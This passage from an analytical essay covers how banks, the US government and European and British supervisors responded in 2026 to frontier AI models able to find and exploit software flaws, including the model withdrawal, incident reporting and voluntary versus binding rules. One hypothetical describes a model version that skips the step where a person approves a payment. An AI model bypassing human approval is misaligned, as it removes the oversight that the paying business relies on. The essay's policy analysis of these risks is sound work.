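The remark is in some tension with Dimon's earlier support for the limits on Mythos. JPMorgan had been one of the first companies to get the model. He can consistently believe that Anthropic released it responsibly and that banks are paying too much to deal with the consequences, though JPMorgan has had more help than most.

As a description of what happened, the comparison is unfair in one respect, because the developers didn't create the flaws. OpenBSD's flaw was 27 years old when Mythos Preview found it, and a foreign intelligence service might have found it first. The developers made such flaws much cheaper to find and exploit, for defenders and eventually for attackers, so banks now have to pay to fix old flaws they could once live with.

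The complaint about price is stronger. One bank's chief executive said the bank had switched to cheaper models for almost everything except work on the cyber weaknesses that the leading laboratories had exposed. If only two or three companies sell a model good enough for that work, they can charge a lot.

None of the executives said how much their banks pay the developers, and it may be a small part of the total cost. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, for example, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Suppose a bank gets 40 findings for that price, and two engineers, each paid $5,000 a week, need a week to check each finding and to write, test and install the fix. The bank would pay its own staff and contractors $400,000 for this work, twenty times the price of the search.

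The largest published estimate is for a separate problem, rebuilding banks' encryption systems. Banks use encryption to protect logins, card payments and messages to other banks. In the week before the Financial Times report, the National Security Agency, which protects the government's most sensitive communications, warned that new findings disclosed by technology companies seriously threatened encryption systems. The Boston Consulting Group estimated that rebuilding these systems hurriedly would cost the world's banks $25 billion, compared with about $12 billion for an orderly transition.

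Dimon spoke in November, probably before the agency's warning, and the $25 billion is not what banks pay for AI defenses. Several headlines still combined the two stories, including Tiarsmith (2026), *Jamie Dimon Says It's Like "Buying A Fire Extinguisher From The Arsonists"*.

Haste would account for $13 billion of the estimate. To change its encryption, a bank has to find every place it uses the old methods, including inside products it bought, and then switch at the same time as the companies at the other end of each connection. With enough time, it can do much of this when it replaces equipment anyway. Most banks had counted on that time. A G7 expert group had set 2035 as the deadline for moving to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and only 8 percent of banks in the European Union had a plan for the move. Hong Kong's banks scored 2.3 out of 10 for readiness in their regulator's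 first assessment.

An executive at a large American bank expected the cost of updating systems to exceed the savings the bank had promised from AI. A European investor in banks thought the savings would disappear. The $800 million in benefits that Bank of America reported from AI gives a rough check. If a bank of that size had to pay 4 percent of the $25 billion, an invented but plausible share, its bill would be $1 billion, equal to 15 months of benefits if the $800 million is a yearly figure.

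So the executive could easily be right about the next year or two. The claim is harder to believe over ten years, because a bank rebuilds its encryption once and the benefits come every year. It would hold only if other security costs also stay high, which they may. Those costs include the revenue a bank forgoes when its engineers work on security instead of new products. Stuart Riley, HSBC's chief information officer, told staff that the bank was redirecting its technology teams toward protection against cyber attacks.

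Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had taken steps that were "pro-safety and commercially costly," such as delaying the release of Mythos to give defenders more time. He answered the accusation that Anthropic behaved like an arsonist, but didn't address the price of defense. Anthropic gave up some sales in the spring and may recover them from the same banks later.

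Neither side had offered to pay for everyone else. The companies that signed the August letter, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Visa and Mastercard, recommended giving advanced AI to infrastructure operators, repairing the riskiest flaws faster and increasing government spending on cyber defense. But they made no financial commitments in the letter, according to IANS Research's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026). A large bank can absorb its share of the cost, but a town water utility that can't afford its ordinary patches would need outside funding.

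## June to December 2026: what governments and supervisors did

Banks that resented paying for frontier models could also lose access to them. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Until Anthropic restored them on July 1, companies that had been using the models to find flaws in their own software had to manage without them.

The administration did this despite mostly opposing AI regulation. Over the same summer, European supervisors told banks to prepare for faster attacks, and existing laws already allowed them to require it.

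### Washington's unpublished rules

In June, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would let the government examine their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly said that it did not require a license, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A month would give officials time to test a model's hacking skills and warn banks and utilities before the model's public release.

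The Commerce Department used export controls on June 12. These normally restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, but American law can also treat giving it to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A New York bank could therefore break the rules by sharing the technology with a British engineer on its own security team.

The controls allowed only US nationals to use the models, but Anthropic suspended them for all customers to be sure of complying, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check the nationality of every engineer at every customer. Project Glasswing, which had given defenders early access to Mythos, came to a halt.

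OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model that summer at the government's request. Lawfare concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The rules of any such system were not public. In September, groups ranging from the consumer advocate Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute signed the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

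In public, Trump favored leaving safety to the companies. On September 29, he said AI leaders "have to self-police" (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*). Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House that day (Nolan, 2026, *AI's biggest players promise to police themselves at the White House*), and ACI published its list of members. The accord is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

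On December 3 the White House added deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. All six companies develop AI models or make the chips for them. No bank, airline or utility signed, although these companies would have to cope if a model failed.

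Jamaica Gleaner's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reported from San Francisco that startup founders were delighted, and judged that the country was further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier. That fairly describes the published rules, but the government still has a great deal of power over AI because it can take the best models off the market overnight. Companies have no way to predict how it will use that power.

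### What stops when a model is switched off

A hypothetical bank has five AI tools on the morning of Friday, June 12. One is a fraud model the bank built itself, and the other four run on one of the withdrawn models.

| Tool | What happens | What the bank can fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud scores for card payments | Keeps working | Nothing needed |
| Briefings for client meetings | Stops | Bankers read the files themselves |
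| Assistant for call center staff | Stops | Staff search the manual while the customer waits |
| Agent that repairs faulty payments | Stops | The clerks who still work there |
| Search for flaws in the bank's software | Stops | An older model, which finds fewer |

Losing the payment agent is more serious than losing the briefings, which bankers can do without for a while. The agent checks payments that arrive with a misspelled name or an old account number against the bank's records, and corrects 6,000 of them a day. The bank used to have 120 clerks for this work, who could each correct 50 payments a day, but it has kept only 30, for difficult cases.

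Without the agent, the 30 clerks repair 1,500 payments a day and another 4,500 pile up. The models were unavailable for 12 banking days, so the backlog would reach 54,000. The agent could probably clear it within a day or two of its return, but by then some wages and supplier payments would be nearly three weeks late.

In June the bank could have switched to another model, since the Commerce Department withdrew only two. But a different model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the bank would have to test it before using it for payments. A prudent bank does this testing in advance, perhaps by sending 5 percent of its faulty payments, or 300 a day, to a second developer's model all year. This costs money, and it doesn't help if officials withdraw both developers' models at once.

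The tool that searches for software flaws is the hardest to replace because few models are good at it. The bank keeps its existing reports, but it can't use the model to check whether a repair worked or to look for the next flaw. Meanwhile, competitors' models keep improving, and attackers will eventually get some of them. In May, Anthropic's chief executive guessed that other American developers were one to three months behind. If he was right, the 19 days used up at least a fifth of the defenders' head start.

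Officials need some way to stop a dangerous model. If a developer discovered that strangers could trick its model into emptying accounts, a sensible bank would want to stop using it at once rather than get a month's notice. The June controls addressed a different danger, which was who might obtain the technology. When that is the concern, officials could probably give banks and utilities a few days to switch, or let them keep a restricted version.

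### The AI Deployer Council

On November 19, JPMorgan, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, John Deere, Pfizer and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council to get more say in such decisions. In an open letter setting out their policy agenda, they complained that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*). They also argued that deploying AI in people's everyday lives is different from building it.

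John Bailey, the council's adviser, told Axios that developers have to report incidents to regulators but don't have to pass the information on to the businesses that use their models. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and starting January 1, 2027, New York will require large developers to report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

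Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that the new version of its model sometimes skips the step where a person approves a payment. It tells California on March 12, within the deadline, and sends its customers a corrected version on March 15. An airline that uses the model to pay 400 invoices a day could have put a clerk back in charge on March 1 if it had been told that day. Instead, the faulty version handles another 5,600 invoices before the correction arrives.

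In 2021 the federal banking agencies set a precedent by requiring companies that provide certain services to banks to tell those banks as soon as possible about a computer incident likely to disrupt the services for four hours or more. Because the rule concerns interruptions, a model that keeps running but makes bad decisions might never trigger it. It is also uncertain whether an AI developer counts as one of these service providers.

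Developers could reasonably object that a notice to thousands of customers will soon reach attackers too. To reduce that risk, they could limit the notice to the affected version, the behavior to watch for and a temporary precaution, and leave out how to trigger the fault. They could also object to the volume, since a bank that receives fifty trivial notices a week will stop reading them. Both objections are reasons to draft the duty carefully, but they don't seem strong enough to rule it out.

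JPMorgan could probably get such notices by writing them into its contracts, but a local hospital that accepts the developer's standard terms can't. A legal duty would therefore help small companies more than it would help the seven that are asking for a bigger role.

John Bailey also worried that officials might respond to an incident with a "kill switch". He said that shutting a model down abruptly could create new risks for companies that have built it into critical systems. Companies had already seen an example of this in the June episode.

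The council resembles ACI, and JPMorgan and FedEx belong to both, but they do different jobs.

| | ACI | AI Deployer Council |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nearly fifty infrastructure companies in September, and more since | Seven large companies that use AI |
| Sellers of AI models | Google, Microsoft and Amazon are members | None |
| Purpose | Protect essential services from attacks and failures | Win AI users more influence over policy |
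| Method | Guidance, joint planning and work with agencies | An open letter, lobbying and a public case for AI |

The most important difference is that the council includes no model sellers. ACI would have trouble demanding that developers disclose their incidents because Google and Microsoft would have to agree, whereas the council doesn't need their agreement. But the council also wants to persuade a skeptical public that AI is beneficial, so it may want incident reports to reach only its members' security staff.

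### A European warning and a deadline

The ESRB's board rated systemic cyber risk "severe" in June, up from "elevated" in March. It published a formal warning on July 7, announced in the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

Its main concern, like Dimon's in May, was that frontier models leave banks too little time to patch. It expects some "unpatchable time windows", when attackers can exploit a flaw before a bank has tested and installed the patch.

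The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) cited a British government test as evidence of the AI models' progress. The test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34 percent of it on average, and the newest could complete all of it on the same budget. The ESRB acknowledged that there was little data on what the models do outside tests, and it expected them to help defenders more than attackers in the long run.

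The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) also describes three gaps that the models widen: between countries, between attackers and defenders, and between rich and poor institutions. The gap between countries puts Europe at a disadvantage. Mistral is the only prominent developer with its headquarters in the EU, and American developers at first gave European institutions no access to their strongest cyber models. Institutions in only some member states later got access, and the June controls then ended it. The ESRB concluded that European banks could not assume they would get future models early.

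The gap between institutions could hurt customers first. In the mildest of the ESRB's three hypothetical scenarios, criminals use frontier models against smaller banks and cryptocurrency firms. The financial system survives and most of the banks lose little, but authorities have to wind down one bank, and several crypto firms go bankrupt. The ESRB did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

It agreed with Dimon on the central point, warning that defensive efforts "by single entities would be insufficient" because banks share suppliers, cloud services and open-source code. It called for developers, software makers, banks and authorities to coordinate their response.

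A warning is not binding, but the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, told them to produce an action plan with concrete measures by October 31. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law behind this demand, requires financial firms to manage their technology risks and keep a register of their technology suppliers. The ESRB warned that the register may miss the suppliers' own suppliers, which is where shared open-source code is likely to go unnoticed.

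The EU's AI Act applies to the models themselves, including American ones sold in Europe, and has stricter rules for models that pose systemic risk. It can require developers to assess and reduce that risk, but it can't require the US government to let a French bank use the model.

### The Bank of England plans for recovery

The Bank of England said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same day as the ESRB's warning, that the new models significantly increased the risk to financial stability. Two days later its governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), explained the Bank's thinking in a letter to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee.

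He was a little calmer than the ESRB. He wrote that success in a simulation does not prove that a model can reliably attack a well-defended bank. The models still struggled to work persistently and covertly in realistic conditions, and they were expensive to run at scale. But he did not expect these limits to last, because models had already overcome obstacles that experts had thought important.

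Bailey also warned that constant repairs could disrupt the whole financial system even without an attacker. As an example of a repair gone wrong, the ESRB cited the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled computers around the world in July 2024, at an estimated cost of more than $5 billion to Fortune 500 companies alone.

The Bank of England was therefore considering whether to expect more of the systems that matter most to the country. One option was a "bare metal rebuild", in which a bank starts with empty machines and reinstalls everything in an isolated environment, in case the attacker has hidden something in the old ones. Another was a "stand-in facility" that provides a minimum service while the main system is down. For example, customers might be able to withdraw £100 a day and receive their wages, but not apply for a mortgage. Either option would be expensive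 to maintain and might never be used.

Bailey planned to give more weight in the bank's cyber stress tests to attacks that hit several firms at once, and to consult on new expectations for managing cyber risk. He also wanted Britain to start using its regime for critical third parties, which lets regulators supervise technology companies that the financial system can't do without. The Treasury was about to name the first of these companies in July.

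Like ACI, he tied the safety of finance to the resilience of energy and telecommunications. In Britain, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank of England and the banks' trade association jointly chair, deals with such problems. It issued guidance on frontier AI in June, five months before ACI did, with help from the government's cyber security agency. But the group covers only finance, while ACI, despite its gaps, includes power and telephone companies.

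### The G7's simulated attacks

G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok in mid-October. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said afterwards that they had agreed to hold exercises on frontier AI. Kommersant's *Страны G7 проведут ИИ-стресс-тесты для банков* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times story, described a plan for "simulated AI attacks" on the largest banks and compared it to the stress tests that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis.

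The official statement was vaguer, saying that ministers had discussed how frontier models affect cyber risk and ways to strengthen "collective preparedness". Radiocor's *G7* described this as only partial confirmation of the newspaper's story. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported that officials had announced no date.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion, with no actual hacking, in which an organizer describes an invented crisis to officials and bankers, in person or on a call, and asks what each of them would do. For example, at nine o'clock three banks in different countries find that someone has altered their payment records. At ten they discover that all three use the same supplier. By eleven somebody has to decide whether to stop payments between the countries, and a European bank asks for an American model that might find the flaw.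 The exercise is useful if it reveals that nobody knows who can approve that request.

The comparison with stress tests therefore overstates what a discussion among ministers does. In a stress test, a regulator calculates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession, and a weak result can restrict what the bank pays its shareholders. A discussion produces no comparable figure or penalty.

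In August the Bank of Japan's *G7サイバー・エキスパート・グループによる2026年クロスボーダー協調演習実施の公表* (2026) announced a cross-border exercise by the G7 Cyber Expert Group. The Bank of England and the US Treasury jointly lead the group, and Bailey expected it to speed up its work on AI considerably.

Countries outside the G7 have less influence. Eelco Heinen, the Dutch finance minister, complained in Bangkok that a few countries own a technology that could harm the whole world, Kommersant reported. *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Sweden's financial regulator was examining how Swedish banks and insurers protect themselves. The Financial Stability Board, which advises the wider G20, has proposed twelve voluntary practices for financial firms that use AI. Bailey, who also chairs the board, urged G20 ministers to act before the technology outpaced existing safeguards, according to FStech's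 *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats*.

American banking agencies have asked for much less. Their April guidance on models isn't binding and doesn't cover generative AI or agents. It also set no deadline comparable to October 31, when a bank in Frankfurt had an AI-related plan due. Examiners can still criticize a bank for managing any risk badly.

### Voluntary cooperation or binding rules

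The evidence from 2026 that voluntary cooperation is faster than legislation is weaker than one might expect. Supporters usually begin with this argument, saying that a group of companies can issue advice without waiting for a legislature and revise it when the next model comes out.

| Date | Action | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Practical steps for British financial firms | Authorities, under existing rules |
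| June 2026 | British guidance on frontier AI | Banks and authorities together |
| June 12, 2026 | Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Authorities, by order |
| October 31, 2026 | Action plans from the euro area's largest banks | Authorities, under existing rules |
| November 24, 2026 | ACI's guidance | Companies |
| December 2027 | EU security rules for digital products apply in full | Legislators, by a law of 2024 |

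Authorities that already had the power to act moved faster than ACI. New laws were far slower, and an AI rule that takes three years to take effect may be written for models nobody uses any more. Speed is therefore a good argument against writing detailed technical rules now, but a weak one against using existing powers.

DORA and ACI both leave gaps in coverage. DORA covers small banks and insurers that Dimon would never contact, but not power companies. ACI spans 12 sectors but includes only a small part of each. An American law could in principle cover both the sectors and their small operators, but it would impose costs that a town water utility can't afford. The ESRB noted that many costs of defense are fixed, so they burden small institutions most.

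The best argument for rules is that they can be enforced. An alliance can do little about a member that puts off an expensive precaution. A voluntary promise to tell customers about serious incidents would probably fail when they needed it, because a developer with such an incident to report has the most reason to keep quiet. Rules can also fail if the penalties are weak. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the $500 million in yearly revenue at which its law begins to apply.

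The White House accord has no published penalty, but its signatories know what the Commerce Department did in June. A developer that breaks its commitment to the president may fear losing its market more than paying a fine, which makes the accord stronger than it looks. The accord is also unpredictable, because the threat depends on one administration's discretion and the public can't see the terms.

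The ESRB acknowledged that regulation can slow urgent repairs, because banks must test and document every change to their systems. Voluntary groups have more room to try a faster procedure and drop it if it fails.

Governments have the advantage in intelligence, as ACI's founders more or less conceded in May. A supervisor can also see confidential information from every bank. Bailey told Parliament that he could not disclose what individual firms had revealed about their defenses. Firms share this information in large part because he keeps it confidential. Companies may still be franker with each other than with an official who can punish them, so ACI could learn things that no regulator would hear.

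Binding rules seem most clearly justified for notifying customers of incidents and maintaining some minimum ability to recover. Neither requirement will go out of date when the next model is released. Advice on how to patch faster or supervise an agent changes every few months, and companies are better placed to write it.

### What Dimon has asked for

Dimon's requests have been modest. He wants a chance for ACI to advise the government, fewer repeated questions from regulators, and no agency that approves models before release. His bank's new council also wants to be included in policy discussions, and its adviser has pointed to the gap in incident reports. None of this would place a new duty on companies that use AI, such as JPMorgan.

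Dimon has defended only one strong measure, government control over who gets the most dangerous models. He defended it about two weeks after Anthropic restored access, so he presumably knew that such control could also take the model away from the defenders using it. The two positions are consistent if officials decide who receives a model first and warn existing users before withdrawing it. Companies can't tell whether the administration would give such a warning until it publishes its framework.
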